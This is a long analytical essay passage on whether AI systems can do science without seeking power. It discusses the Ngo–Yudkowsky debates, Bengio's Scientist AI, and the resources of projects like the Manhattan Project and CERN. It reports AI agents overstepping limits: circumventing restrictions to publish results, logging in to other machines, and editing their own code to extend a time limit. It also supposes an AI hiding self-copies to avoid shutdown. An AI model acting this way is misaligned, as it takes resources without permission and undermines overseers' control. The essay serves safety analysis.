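An AI that works on a scientific problem can acquire an opponent if its goal conflicts with the aims of the people in charge. Suppose a laboratory lets a system work on the Riemann hypothesis until the end of the month, when the computers will be needed for weather forecasts. If the system cares only about finding a proof, this schedule conflicts with its goal. If the staff notice it copying itself to other machines, they will switch it off sooner, so it has a reason to hide the copies. As Thorstad remarks, a system that wanted to disempower people would hardly tell us its plans. The mathematics is no more adversarial, but the task now has two of the four properties that make a task adversarial, because somebody responds to the system's actions and the system benefits from hiding information.

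This conflict depends on the system's goal, which designers can influence. If the system wants a proof only on the terms it was given, then staff who switch it off at the deadline are helping it do what it wants. If it wants a proof regardless of those terms, its overseers are in its way even though they want the same theorem proved. So the commenter's claim holds only if the parties agree on the means and on when to stop, as well as on the result.

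The overseers also don't become opponents merely because the system values its options. According to Thorstad, Gallow argues that disempowering people might close off options, for example by leaving fewer agents to interact with.

### Opposition and open-ended goals

Opponents and open-ended goals thus encourage different parts of power-seeking. A goal is open-ended here if, as far as the agent can tell, more resources would keep helping, even if a single proof would achieve it.

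| | More resources soon stop helping | More resources keep helping |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody opposes the agent | Fetching milk: little reason to seek power | Minsky's machine: gathers resources without limit, including people's |
| Somebody opposes the agent | Keeping a factory supplied with rare earths: builds a reserve, which may have to grow if the rival finds ways round it | A war of conquest: gathers resources, weakens the rival and hides its plans |

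An agent without an opponent can still benefit from gathering resources, staying in operation and keeping its options open, as long as its goal is open-ended and it has time to use what it gathers. Weakening others for its own sake, guarding against deliberate interference and concealing plans all require someone who might get in the way.

Premise 3 is therefore right about deception and about power over other people's choices, but it gives a poor reason for trusting an AI with science. A rule that allowed every task without an opponent would allow Minsky's machine. A limit on time and computing would stop the machine, unless it began treating the people enforcing the limit as opponents.

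## Whether scientific tasks are bounded

A limit on time and computing is a minor constraint if the work needs little of either. Premise 4 is that science is like this, because a scientific task has a fixed standard that can be met without steering the world. Ngo, Yudkowsky and several other researchers have been arguing about this since 2021, and they agree more about mathematics than about laboratory work.

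### Nine tasks

Ngo wrote his list in reply to *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?*. The post ranks every possible plan for curing cancer by how likely it is to work, and argues that most of the promising ones would gather resources in ways that are bad for people. Ngo noticed that this argument uses no facts about cancer, so he replaced curing cancer with other tasks. The table lists all nine tasks and adds two questions about each.

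| Task | Does it depend on the outside world? | Is there an opponent? |
|---|---|---|
| Beat a chess grandmaster | No | Yes |
| Write a poem as good as Shakespeare's | Partly, since readers judge it | No |
| Solve the Riemann hypothesis | No | No |
| Found a billion-dollar company | Yes | Usually |
| Cure cancer | Yes | No |
| Found a ten-trillion-dollar company | Yes | Yes |
| Take over the United States | Yes | Yes |
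| Solve the alignment problem | Partly | Arguably |
| Take over the galaxy | Yes | Probably |

Besides chess, Ngo thought the post's argument very likely failed for the poem and probably failed for the Riemann hypothesis. One possible difference between curing cancer and playing chess is that people need a lot of initiative and planning to cure cancer. Ngo replied that people are badly built for abstract thinking, which is why programs beat us so easily at chess, and that a system with less initiative than ours might therefore beat us at curing cancer too.

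One commenter said that safety depends on how easy and how isolated a task is, and counted the Riemann hypothesis as safe because it is isolated, though hard. Founding a company is also hard, but it is bound up with the rest of the world. This test does not separate scientific tasks from strategic ones, since chess passes despite having an opponent and curing cancer, which has no opponent, may fail. Another participant accepted the two factors but asked why danger should begin at one particular level of difficulty rather than at half or ten times that level.

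Isolation also depends on what the AI is allowed to do. One participant imagined an AI searching for the plan most likely to beat a grandmaster, with no restriction on the kind of plan. The AI might tell the player to ask the grandmaster how his trip to Madrid went. The grandmaster would realize that the player knew about his affair, and would lose on purpose. Ordinary chess programs can't do this because they output only chess moves and model only the board.

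Ngo wanted to know how agentic the first AI able to do a given scientific task would have to be. He wasn't asking what a very capable agent would do with the task, since he thought such an agent would behave badly whatever the task. He hoped that the first AIs to do groundbreaking science would be comparatively bad at seizing power. Humans took over the world without first solving the Riemann hypothesis, because evolution shaped their intelligence more for building civilizations than for mathematics. Training could give an AI the opposite strengths. Ngo admitted that this hope fails once systems become so capable that they could easily seize power even if it were one of their weaker skills.

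In a write-up of his views, Ngo pointed out that people had expected chess, Go and protein folding to require much more general intelligence than the programs that eventually mastered them. He expected the pattern to continue until AI was superhuman at proving theorems, programming and many kinds of scientific research. He also argued that chimpanzees have brains much like ours but never developed technology, mainly because evolution hadn't selected them for the skills it requires. Beth Barnes, an AI researcher, doubted the comparison. She thought predicting the world and influencing it had much more in common than surviving among chimpanzees and doing science. If so, an AI trained to be an excellent scientist may be better at seizing power than Ngo hoped.

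### The Riemann hypothesis and nanomachinery

Ngo expected Yudkowsky to disagree with him about theorem-proving. Yudkowsky commented that he was "pretty fine" with something proving the Riemann hypothesis before the world ends, but not with an AI designing nanomachinery, tiny machines built by factories that proteins would make. He called these "legitimately different orders of problem" and did not think it was a coincidence that only the nanomachinery could have a pivotal impact, meaning one large enough to change humanity's strategic position.

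Designing nanomachinery is a scientific task without an opponent, so Yudkowsky was rejecting premise 4 for at least one part of science. He gave two separate reasons. One is a design's impact, which concerns what people could do with it. A simple recipe for a poison might do great harm even if it took very little optimization to find, so a design's impact doesn't show that only a dangerous system could produce it.

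The difficulty of a scientific task depends partly on whether its parts can be tested separately. Suppose a machine has ten parts, and one design in a thousand works for each part. If a laboratory can test the parts separately, it needs about 1,000 tests for each, or 10,000 in all. If it can test only the finished machine, one combination in 10³⁰ works, and testing at random is almost certain to fail. Both tasks take about 100 bits of selection, but in the second case nearly all of them have to come from a designer who can predict how untested parts will behave. Long proofs are usually closer to the first case, because a mathematician can check each step separately.

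Yudkowsky also thought a task's limits mattered more than how people supervised the AI. After Ngo outlined several ways of training an AI, Yudkowsky commented that he could agree with one reading of the outline, but that "all of the work is being carried by the boundedness of the tasks", with human feedback contributing little or nothing. Ngo thought most of the danger came from open-ended reinforcement learning, in which an AI learns by trial and error without a limited task. Both men therefore thought bounded tasks were safer, but they disagreed about how much of science consists of them.

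In his first conversation with Ngo, Yudkowsky warned that people who don't understand what doing science and taking over the world have in common will overestimate how far an AI can go in one without the other.

### Experiments that nobody can plan in advance

Soares, who joined the discussion of Ngo's list, described something the two have in common. The world is too large and unpredictable for anyone to write out a full plan for a research project before it starts. A complete plan would need an instruction for every possible sequence of results, like the doctor's plan that had to cover 10²⁰ histories of one patient. A biologist doing the work will see only one of these sequences and can think about each result when it arrives. Soares adds that a surprising result may force her to rethink her concepts, so an advance plan would have to include the new concepts for every possible surprise.

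This matters for proposals to ask an AI for a plan without letting it act. According to Soares, an AI asked for a plan this hard could respond in four ways:

- It finds no plan.
- It runs out of memory or time.
- It proposes a plan that involves running another reasoning system during the project.
- It asks people to feed it observations as they come in, and gives them one step at a time, which they probably won't understand.

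The first two are useless. In the others, people still depend on the aims of whatever is doing the reasoning.

Other participants tested the idea on chess by asking whether a book of instructions could help a beginner beat Magnus Carlsen. One of them used game records to estimate how often Black would make the expected reply in a well-known opening. The estimates for six moves ranged from 55% to 100%, and the chance that Black would make all six expected replies was about 20%. Even if each expected reply had a 98% chance, a 40-move game would follow the book less than half the time.

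Soares made an exception that weakens the case against premise 4. He thought it plausible that people could cure cancer with "a stupid amount of high-speed trial and error", without a plan that involved much reasoning. Keefe and Szostak found their ATP-binding proteins this way. So how much foresight a scientific task needs depends partly on how cheaply a laboratory can run tests.

His argument does show that research with slow, surprising experiments needs something that can reason while the work is going on. But a group of scientists who give an AI one limited job after another could fill that role, so the research doesn't require a single AI with a long-term goal.

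### Research in four-hour pieces

Barnett and Gillen argue that this arrangement would be either too slow or unsafe. They imagine an AI assistant that can quickly do four hours' worth of human research and report back. A researcher who works 12 hours a day and wants to go 30 times as fast needs 360 hours of work a day from it. She would have to review 90 tasks a day, or one every eight minutes, which is too fast to properly understand what the assistant has done. Some tasks, such as a proof that would take a person 12 hours, also can't be split into four-hour pieces that she can judge separately.

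If the assistant forgets everything after each task, it will spend much of its time catching up. With memory, it can build up skills and plan across tasks, and its work is no longer limited to four hours.

The difficulty comes largely from the speed. A researcher who wanted to go three times as fast would hand out nine tasks a day and have 80 minutes for each. She would still have to decide what the assistant may remember, but she could read its notes. Barnett and Gillen want speed because a less careful group may build a dangerous AI first, so the pressure comes from rivals rather than from the science itself.

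### Scoring an answer without its effects

Barnett and Gillen call a task outcome-oriented if people can describe the result they want but not the steps that lead to it. Telling a cook to bake a cake is more outcome-oriented than giving her an exact recipe. If a goal concerns only an outcome, then once you know the outcome, knowing what the agent did tells you nothing more about whether it succeeded:

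P(success | outcome, actions) = P(success | outcome).

Curing cancer is one of their examples. Success might mean a treatment that removes every cancer cell and leaves the patient otherwise unharmed. Nobody could plan for every obstacle in advance, so they argue that an AI able to cure cancer must work out its actions from the effects it aims to produce. They add that such an AI could still have rules about what it may do to produce them.

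The validity of a mathematical proof depends only on what the proof contains, and a computer can check it before anybody uses the proof.

In the discussion under the report, a commenter argued that much of science is bounded in this way. A chess program can choose strong moves without considering whether anybody will switch it off, and an AI could likewise produce good research if developers scored its answers on their scientific merit and not on what happened afterwards. The commenter thought an AI able to build a fusion rocket would be dangerous by default, but one able to design a rocket from general principles probably wouldn't be.

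Barnett and Gillen replied that a good rocket design is one that works when somebody builds it. An AI that ignored this might choose a design that fails because of a weakness in the metal. Scientific merit also depends on the world, because people judge research partly by how useful it will be to them. *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies* similarly treats even a cancer cure printed on paper as an example of steering the future towards a narrow target.

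They then suggested that the AI could avoid this problem by designing a rocket that would work in an imaginary world, similar enough to ours for the engineering to carry over, without aiming at any effect on the real one. The commenter largely accepted this, but warned against including too much detail. A simulation that modelled people trying to stop the construction of a reactor, for instance, might teach the AI how to get round them. The commenter also conceded that a fully automated scientist, which ran its own experiments, would have to act on the world and would therefore be dangerous.

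The remaining dispute was over which method an AI would learn. The commenter expected training to produce the simpler one, solving the problem without considering how the answer will affect the world. Barnett and Gillen thought that the ability to handle new obstacles would matter more than simplicity, and that for cancer, designers can describe success only in terms of living patients. They accepted that proof search doesn't have this problem. Yet their report lists the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem beside the Manhattan Project as an example of large-scale science, so a project can be very large without being outcome-oriented in the way that worries them.

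Another commenter pointed out that "design a fusion rocket" could mean meeting very different standards. The most demanding standard would be to write instructions that let a moderately competent team launch successfully on the first attempt. If the engineers are willing to build prototypes, measure what goes wrong and ask the AI again, much of the selection among designs happens through testing, and the AI needs less foresight. Premise 4 is more plausible for science done this way.

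Proofs and cures also differ in how sure anyone can be that they meet the standard. Once a computer has checked a proof, very little doubt is left. If *n* patients take a treatment and none relapses, we can be 95% confident only that the true relapse rate is below about 3/*n*, which is 1% for 300 patients and 0.1% for 3,000. An AI told to make certain that a cure works could therefore always use more patients. Doctors choose the size of a trial in advance, so the bound on the task is one they set rather than a property of the disease.

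### An AI that explains instead of acting

In 2025 Yoshua Bengio, one of the pioneers of deep learning, and colleagues proposed a design that relies on premise 4. Their paper *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* describes a "Scientist AI" that would explain the world from observations instead of acting in it. One part would generate theories to explain the data, and another would use the theories to answer questions. Since several theories may fit the data, the system would average their answers according to how probable each theory is:

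P(answer | data) = sum over theories of P(answer | theory) × P(theory | data).

Suppose there are two theories of how a tumour grows. One has a probability of 0.7 and implies a 90% chance that a compound will shrink the tumour, and the other has a probability of 0.3 and implies a 20% chance. The system should answer 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.69. Its training would reward it for accurate probabilities, with no extra reward if somebody made the compound or the patient recovered. Bengio and colleagues also suggest using the system as a guard that estimates how likely an AI agent's next action is to cause harm, so that the agent's operators could block actions above a chosen risk.

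Years earlier, Yudkowsky had argued that an AI that only produces plans can hardly think much differently from an agent, because anyone could turn it into one by connecting its outputs to a motor. The Scientist AI differs somewhat more from an agent, because its developers would train it to estimate what is true and not to find plans that succeed. But a user could ask it which of ten experiments would be most informative, run that experiment, add the result to the data and ask again, and a program that did this automatically would be an agent.

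Barnes's comment also applies to the Scientist AI design. If predicting the world and influencing it take similar skills, a good enough Scientist AI would know how to seize power. Ngo hoped that an AI scientist would be bad at seizing power. Bengio and colleagues instead rely on the system having no goals of its own and on people being careful about what they ask it.

### Mathematics in 2026

Participants in the discussion of Ngo's list also disagreed about whether it matters how rare good plans are. One argued that it matters little as long as people can tell good plans from bad. Finding a good plan takes about 7 bits of optimization if one in a hundred is good and 33 bits if one in ten billion is, and machine learning can supply either amount. Another replied that judging a single plan might take ten hours of thought, so if one plan in ten billion is good, finding it by sampling would take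 about 11 million years of judging. The first suggested training a neural network to imitate the human judge, but the second doubted that this would work for every problem.

Proofs written in a formal language avoid much of this difficulty. If a computer takes one second to check an attempt, 10,000 computers can check ten billion attempts in less than 12 days.

AI systems have made rapid progress in mathematics. The research institute Epoch AI tests them on FrontierMath, a collection of difficult problems whose answers a program can check, with the hardest in Tier 4. According to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), the best system scored about 5% when Epoch launched the tier in July 2025. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected version and then solved the last problem no AI had solved, and Epoch declared the tier saturated. The corrections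 were needed because people can make mistakes when they write down the standard, even in mathematics. According to Epoch's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026), 42% of all FrontierMath problems had errors.

*OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (The Next Web, 2026) describes manuscripts that OpenAI published on 6 October. Many include proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and OpenAI warns that the others could contain errors. One manuscript concerns the Riemann hypothesis, which says that certain zeros of the Riemann zeta function all lie on a single line. The manuscript rules out part of the area where other such zeros might be, which is well short of proving the hypothesis.

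These results are good evidence for premise 4 in mathematics, where the standard is fixed and finding a proof doesn't require changing anything outside the computer. They don't decide between Ngo and Yudkowsky, who both expected AI to be able to do this and disagreed about work such as designing nanomachinery. The results also don't show how little optimization would have been enough, since OpenAI didn't look for the mildest system that could write the proofs.

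The evidence gives less support to Ngo's hope about comparative weakness. OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level on its scale for hacking ability. Astra can do research-level mathematics and is also unusually good at breaking into computers, which would be useful for seizing power. But OpenAI built Astra to be good at many things, so this doesn't show that mathematical skill brings hacking skill.

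Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, a narrower system, is better evidence on that point. It learned by trial and error, with Lean checking its attempts, and solved three of the six problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, though it needed up to three days for some of them. It could only write proofs, so it had the kind of isolation that the commenter on Ngo's list was looking for. A cancer project can be isolated in that way only until someone has to test whether the treatment works in patients.

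## The resources and influence that large scientific projects need

AlphaProof needed little more than computers and a supply of problems. Researchers who test a cancer treatment also need hospitals, money, a regulator's permission and patients who agree to take it, all of which they have to get from other people. If ambitious science has always taken a lot of power over others, people can't do it without steering the world, and premise 4 is doubtful.

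### Cost and staff

The Manhattan Project built the first atomic bombs, the Apollo program put astronauts on the Moon, and the Human Genome Project sequenced human DNA. The Large Hadron Collider (LHC) is a 27-kilometre ring at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva. Physicists discovered the Higgs boson there in 2012 by colliding protons.

The costs in the table are not adjusted for inflation. The figures for the first two projects come from the Congressional Research Service's *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs*. The figure for the third comes from *Human Genome Project*, a fact sheet by NHGRI, the American institute that led much of the work, and the figure for the collider comes from CERN.

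| Project | Duration | Cost | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | 1942–1946 | $2.2 billion | About 125,000 at its peak |
| Apollo | 1960–1973 | $19.4 billion | About 400,000 |
| Human Genome Project | 1990–2003 | About $3 billion | Thousands of researchers at 20 centres |
| LHC | 1994–2008, from approval to first beam | 6.5 billion Swiss francs | About 2,500 CERN staff, and over 17,500 people in all |

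These figures depend on what people count. In *A new accounting for Apollo*, Dreier includes buildings, salaries and overheads in the $25.8 billion total. Contractors employed most of the 400,000 people who worked on Apollo, a figure from Fox Business' *The Apollo 11 Moon landing cost billions of dollars* (2019). CERN's 17,500 people, a figure from *Collaborative Processes in Science and Literature*, include scientists from institutes in more than 70 countries. The genome project's $3 billion also paid for new technology and for studies of mice, flies and yeast. Sequencing human DNA took only a small fraction of the money, according to the Department of Energy's *Budget*.

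Apollo and the Manhattan Project each used about 0.4% of American GDP in their most expensive year. *How much is too much* (Ge and Lu, 2026) calculates that CERN's member states approved the LHC at a total cost of about 0.027% of their GDP, a fifteenth of the share each American project used.

AlphaFold 2, the Google DeepMind program that predicts the shapes of proteins, seems much cheaper. A few dozen people developed it, and the final training run took about eleven days on 128 processor cores designed for AI, although earlier attempts used more. But it learned from about 170,000 structures in the Protein Data Bank, a public archive that biologists have been filling since 1971. If determining a structure costs $100,000 on average, a rough estimate that the archive's American managers have used, the training data cost

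170,000 × $100,000 = $17 billion.

Much of this was public money that governments had already spent, and scientific journals required authors to deposit their structures, so DeepMind didn't have to persuade anybody to pay for the structures or share them. A small project can therefore need little influence of its own if other people used theirs decades earlier.

### What other people had to provide

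The Manhattan Project began with an estimate of about $148 million for 1942 to 1944, roughly a fifteenth of what it cost by 1946. It was expensive partly because nobody knew which way of making bomb fuel would work, so the army built both uranium plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, and plutonium plants at Hanford, Washington. The government made several thousand people leave their homes to clear the land. It also kept the project secret from most of Congress. The Secretary of War discouraged members who asked questions or wanted to visit, and in February 1944 congressional leaders gave the War Department what amounted to a blank cheque. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, wrote that they still knew nothing about it.

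Apollo needed public enthusiasm rather than secrecy. Congress decided to fund it in 1961, after the Soviet Union put the first person in space. One of the program's official goals was American preeminence in space. Dreier (2026), in *3 charts that show how Artemis compares to Apollo*, writes that the United States funded it "like a race it had to win".

The Congressional Research Service attributes the large budgets of the Manhattan Project and Apollo partly to a perceived threat, a single clear goal and a government that was itself the customer. It contrasts them with American energy research after the oil crises of the 1970s. President Carter called that effort the moral equivalent of war, but its goals sometimes conflicted, and at its peak it received a quarter of the share of GDP that the other two did. Fear of a rival raised spending on the bomb and the Moon landing and also set their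 pace, so the money a project obtains is a poor measure of what its scientific problem demands.

The genome project had to obtain consent. Researchers advertised for blood donors in a Buffalo newspaper and kept them anonymous. About 70% of the sequence came from one donor. At a meeting in Bermuda, the participating laboratories agreed to release their data quickly, so none could keep the sequence to itself. The American agencies spent 3 to 5% of their genome budgets on studying the ethical, legal and social issues.

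CERN needed the agreement of several governments, some of which had recently been at war with each other. Engelen and 't Hart (2021), in *CERN*, credit much of its success to its 1953 convention, which forbids military work and requires CERN to publish its results. Each member state has one vote on the Council, which controls the budget and appoints a Director-General for a single five-year term. CERN's physicists therefore got an enormous machine without much control over the states that paid for it.

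### Granted, taken and kept

People grant a resource when they hand it over for a purpose they know about, and can check how it is used and withdraw it. An agent takes a resource when it obtains it without the holder's consent or by deceiving the holder. It can also keep a granted resource after the purpose has ended, without asking again.

The Manhattan Project got some of its resources with the owners' consent and some without it. Copper was scarce during the war, so the project borrowed more than 13,000 tonnes of silver from the Treasury to make magnets at Oak Ridge, and returned the last of it in 1970. The government took the land legally and compensated the owners, but often against their wishes. The money from Congress falls in between, because the leaders who approved it had the right to do so but didn't know what they were paying for.

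The Manhattan Project was set up to build a bomb before Germany did, but the institution it created outlasted that goal. When the project officially ended in 1946, its plants passed to a new Atomic Energy Commission, which went on making weapons. In the 1970s they passed to the Department of Energy.

Apollo gave up more of its resources. Its funding fell quickly after 1966, three years before the first landing, and the last crew came home in December 1972. The genome project made its data available to everyone. CERN has lasted, and it tends to have a successor in mind for each machine. Physicists were already considering a proton collider for its 27-kilometre tunnel in the early 1980s, before the tunnel's original machine was running. Ge and Lu estimate that the next collider proposed in Europe, the Future Circular Collider, would cost about $18 billion. Each collider is a bounded task, but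 the effort to understand matter has no obvious end. It stays within limits because CERN has to ask its member states for support each time.

### The collider Congress cancelled

The Reagan administration launched the Superconducting Super Collider, a proton collider, to restore the American lead in particle physics. It would have reached almost three times the energy of the LHC in an 87-kilometre underground ring in Texas.

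The Superconducting Super Collider had an initial budget of about $4.4 billion. By 1991 the Department of Energy estimated the cost at $8.25 billion. In June 1993 GAO, which audits spending for Congress, testified that it would exceed $11 billion (*Federal Research*, 1993). Congress ended the project that October. *The great high-energy write-off* (Robinson, 2015) puts the loss at $2 billion and 10,000 person-years of work.

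Congress cancelled the Superconducting Super Collider even though its physics was sound. The LHC later found the Higgs boson with the same kind of collisions at lower energy. The country could also have paid for the collider, whose $11 billion cost was about 0.16% of American GDP in 1993, less than half the share spent on Apollo in a single year. This case doesn't fit Ge and Lu's conclusion that scientific ambition succeeds only when it matches the size of the economy. After the Cold War, Congress wanted to cut the deficit and had less reason to want the collider.

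Riordan (2016), in *A bridge too far*, puts some of the blame on the physicists. He argues that the project was beyond what they could manage and that a smaller collider would have been much more achievable. Opponents in Congress often pointed out that the laboratory had no fully validated system for controlling costs and schedules. Lack of support and poor management are hard to separate here, because each overrun lost the project votes.

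In April 1992, when Congress had provided about $1.3 billion, GAO's *Federal Research* (1992) had predicted the opposite, that funding would become more likely to continue as the investment grew, even if costs rose. GAO also urged the government to get firm commitments from other countries.

Some physicists had wanted partners from the start. Christopher Llewellyn Smith, who led CERN in the 1990s, recalled the early discussions in an interview with Riordan (2010), *Christopher Llewellyn Smith*. In 1984, Japanese physicists argued for a joint machine, while the Americans were concerned with national leadership. One American laboratory director told him that partners might triple the money, but friction between governments would reduce the gain to a doubling, which the United States could manage alone. Llewellyn Smith, who had just begun advising an inquiry into whether Britain should leave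 CERN, thought this unrealistic. He also recalled that some Europeans suspected the Americans of choosing the collider's energy so that no machine in CERN's tunnel could match it, though he couldn't confirm this.

The cancellation helped the LHC. At the end of 1994, the CERN Council approved construction only in two stages, a plan that CERN's *Switching on the Large Hadron Collider* calls largely impractical. Llewellyn Smith then campaigned for money outside Europe, and Canada, India, Japan and Russia agreed to contribute. In 1996 the Council agreed to build the machine in one stage, and the United States joined the next year.

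### Separating the problem from the campaign

The mass of the Higgs boson doesn't depend on how physicists search for it. Raising money for the search is a different kind of task, because governments respond to what physicists tell them and other scientists want the same money. Drawing on a history of CERN's early years, Engelen and 't Hart describe how its scientists resorted to "offensive selling". The scientists called their requests urgent, warned that the Americans would win, and were tempted to present officials with decisions the scientists had already made. This was milder than anything in Payne's simulated crises, but it was still strategic behaviour aimed at solving a scientific problem.

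Different people can run a project and win support for it. Lyn Evans led the building of the LHC from 1994, while Llewellyn Smith did the diplomacy. Scientists designed and built the detectors, but CERN's management capped investment in each of the two largest at 475 million francs, and each experiment had a board of funding agency representatives that monitored its progress. The scientists were pursuing an ambitious goal under a resource limit that others enforced, and they invented the word "descoping" for giving up functions they could do without.

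Separating the jobs has a drawback, because the people with the money may supply it in a way that makes the work harder. Suppose a machine needs $6 billion of construction, and keeping the site and staff going costs $0.2 billion a year. With a budget of *b* billion dollars a year, the work takes 6/(*b* − 0.2) years. At $1.2 billion a year, it takes six years and costs $7.2 billion. If the legislature cuts this to $0.7 billion a year, it takes twelve years and costs $8.4 billion. For the real Super Collider, GAO estimated in 1993 that yearly funding limits would add between $1.6 billion and $2.4 billion to the cost. According to AIP (1994), the Congressional Research Service later studied 30 large American projects and blamed many of the overruns on Congress for providing less than the projects needed to stay on schedule.

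The sponsors also depend on what the scientists tell them. The civil servants on CERN's Council found the physicists' claims hard to challenge, and someone who wants a project to go ahead has a reason to give a low estimate.

Money can also change the scientific problem. The campaign for the LHC secured a cheaper machine that reused a tunnel, but this left the engineers with a harder problem. The LHC needed far more collisions to make up for its lower energy, and at the time nobody knew how to build detectors that could cope with them.

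### AI agents that do research

An AI agent doing research needs computing time, data, and, for some subjects, a laboratory. People could divide the work as CERN did, obtaining these resources themselves and having the agent work within a fixed budget, but this works only if the agent accepts that limit.

According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), earlier models often stopped and went back to the user when they met a restriction, while a newer model, designed to work alone for very long periods, often kept trying. In one case, it was told to report its results on a public benchmark for training small language models only inside the company, but it got around restrictions to publish them, following the benchmark's rules. The same model had disproved a conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős about distances between points, a problem that had no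 opponent and required nothing from the outside world. The persistence that helps with such a problem can also help an agent find a way past a restriction.

After pausing access and adding a monitor that follows whole sessions, OpenAI replayed some of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The monitor caught many more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged those it missed to be minor. In one case, the model noticed that a computing resource had disappeared and began logging in to other machines. It also tried and failed to reach some that belonged to other employees.

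In an older example of an agent exceeding a budget, the Japanese company Sakana AI reported in 2024 that its automated research system had tried to change its own code to extend a time limit when an experiment ran too long.

These agents overstepped limits to finish a task, and none of the reports describes an agent storing up resources for later, as Minsky's machine would. The agents may have overstepped partly because they forgot their instructions. OpenAI found that its models remembered instructions less well in long sessions, and that training them to remember better kept them within their instructions for longer. The companies also chose which examples to report, so the reports don't show how often agents exceed their limits, or how often they ask for more and accept a refusal.

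An agent will prefer asking for resources to taking them only if asking is practical. Suppose an agent has ten hours of work left, and a second computer would halve that time. If a person takes a day to answer requests, the answer will come too late to help. If the agent can get into another machine without permission in an hour, it will finish in six hours, so an agent that cares only about speed will take the machine. A person who answers within minutes removes that advantage, but Barnett and Gillen's researcher, who has a report to review every eight minutes, would have little time for requests.

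Each request is also an attempt to persuade, in which the agent supplies the estimate of what the extra resources will achieve. CERN's funders had the same problem with the running costs of the experiments, so they set up a Scrutiny Group. Before the partners divided the costs, the group examined what each experiment had spent and what it expected to spend the following year. A laboratory could ask a person with no stake in the project to check an agent's requests in the same way.

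## Opponents hidden inside scientific tasks

When researchers test a cancer drug in patients, the tumour may change in response. The task then has one of the four adversarial properties, even though nobody is trying to make the researchers fail. The other three can also appear in work that looks like pure science: success measured relative to others, a worst case that counts, and information that somebody hides or falsifies.

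### Targets that adapt

If an infection contains a billion bacteria and one in 100 million has a mutation that protects it from a drug, about ten will survive the drug and multiply. Resistant viruses and tumour cells also survive treatment and multiply in this way.

One solution is to give a second drug at the same time. If resistance to the second drug takes a different and equally rare mutation, only one bacterium in 10¹⁶ resists both drugs, and the infection almost certainly contains none. This is why doctors treat tuberculosis and HIV with several drugs at once.

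Advanced cancers often contain resistant cells before treatment starts, and no dose that a patient can tolerate will kill them all. Doctors usually give the highest tolerable dose anyway, until the tumour starts growing again. Zhang, Cunningham and colleagues (2017), in *Integrating evolutionary dynamics into treatment of metastatic castrate-resistant prostate cancer*, argue that this can be unwise. Sensitive and resistant cells compete for space and nutrients, so killing all the sensitive cells also removes the resistant cells' competitors.

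Ecologists have equations for competing species, and a simple version from Zhang, Cunningham and colleagues (2022), in *Evolution-based mathematical models significantly prolong response to abiraterone*, shows the effect. Let *S* and *R* be the numbers of sensitive and resistant cells, on a scale where the tumour has room for 10,000. The resistant cells' growth rate is proportional to

1 − (*R* + *aS*)/10,000,

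where *a* is how much one sensitive cell holds back the resistant cells, compared with one more resistant cell. Suppose *R* is 100, *S* is 8,000 and *a* is 1. The expression equals 0.19. If the drug kills all the sensitive cells, it rises to 0.99, so the resistant cells grow five times as fast. If *a* is 1.5, it is −0.21 while the sensitive cells are there, and the resistant cells die out slowly. Such an advantage for sensitive cells is plausible when there is no drug, because resistant cells spend energy on defences they don't need.

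Zhang and colleagues tested this at the Moffitt Cancer Center in Florida on men with advanced prostate cancer. The men took abiraterone, which blocks an enzyme that the cancer cells use to make testosterone. Doctors tracked each tumour by measuring PSA, a protein that prostate cells release into the blood. Under this approach, called adaptive therapy, a patient stopped taking abiraterone when his PSA fell below half its original value and started again when it climbed back to that original value.

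In an earlier trial of continuous abiraterone with 546 patients, scans showed the cancer progressing after a median of 16.5 months. When Zhang and colleagues published their results, scans had shown progression in only one of the first 11 patients on adaptive therapy. They calculated that the median time to progression would be at least 27 months. These 11 patients had taken 47% of the standard dose on average.

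The 2022 paper compared 17 patients on adaptive therapy with 16 at the same hospital who took the drug continuously. The median time to progression was 33.5 months with adaptive therapy and 14.3 months with continuous treatment. Median survival was 58.5 months with adaptive therapy and 31.3 months with continuous treatment. Four of the 17 were still going on and off the drug after 53 to 70 months.

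These comparisons are weak evidence because the patients were not randomly assigned to treatments. Those in the continuous group had chosen the standard treatment. Mistry (2021), in *On the reporting and analysis of a cancer evolutionary adaptive dosing trial*, pointed out that the first paper left out blood measurements that help to predict how patients fare on abiraterone. The 546 patients in the earlier trial also included men whose PSA never halved, while the adaptive trial admitted only men whose PSA had halved. Mistry concluded that there was not yet evidence of an advantage. Zhang, Cunningham and colleagues (2021), in *Response to Mistry*, agreed that their controls were imperfect and called the trial a proof of concept.

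A large randomized trial had also tested intermittent hormone therapy at an earlier stage of the disease and found no advantage over continuous therapy. Zhang and colleagues blame its design. Patients took the drugs continuously for eight months and could pause only if their PSA had become very low, by which time few sensitive cells would have been left. Their simulations support this explanation, but they already knew the trial's result when they ran the simulations.

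Better evidence may come from *ANZadapt*, a trial that randomly assigns patients to continuous or adaptive treatment with abiraterone or a similar drug. ANZUP, the cancer research group running the trial, aimed to recruit 84 patients in Australia and New Zealand and is now following up those it enrolled.

*Adaptive therapy and its challenges* (Wu, Strobl and Scott, 2026) lists the conditions under which holding back treatment should work. The tumour must contain resistant cells that the highest tolerable dose can't eliminate, and sensitive cells must compete with them, ideally with an advantage when there is no drug. The treatment also mustn't push sensitive cells into a lasting drug-tolerant state. Doctors need a reliable way to measure the tumour, such as PSA for prostate cancer, but many other cancers lack one. *Density dependence and evolvability limit adaptive therapy in non-small cell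 lung cancer*, a study in mice, reports that the approach has limits in lung cancer too.

If these conditions hold, killing more tumour cells gives a worse result. The doctor has to limit the drug but still plan its use carefully, since a fixed schedule of pauses can fail where one that follows each patient's PSA succeeds. Tumour cells can't prepare for the next dose, because natural selection acts only on present conditions, whereas a human enemy who understood the schedule would protect his resistant troops during the pauses.

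### Searching for the evaluator's mistakes

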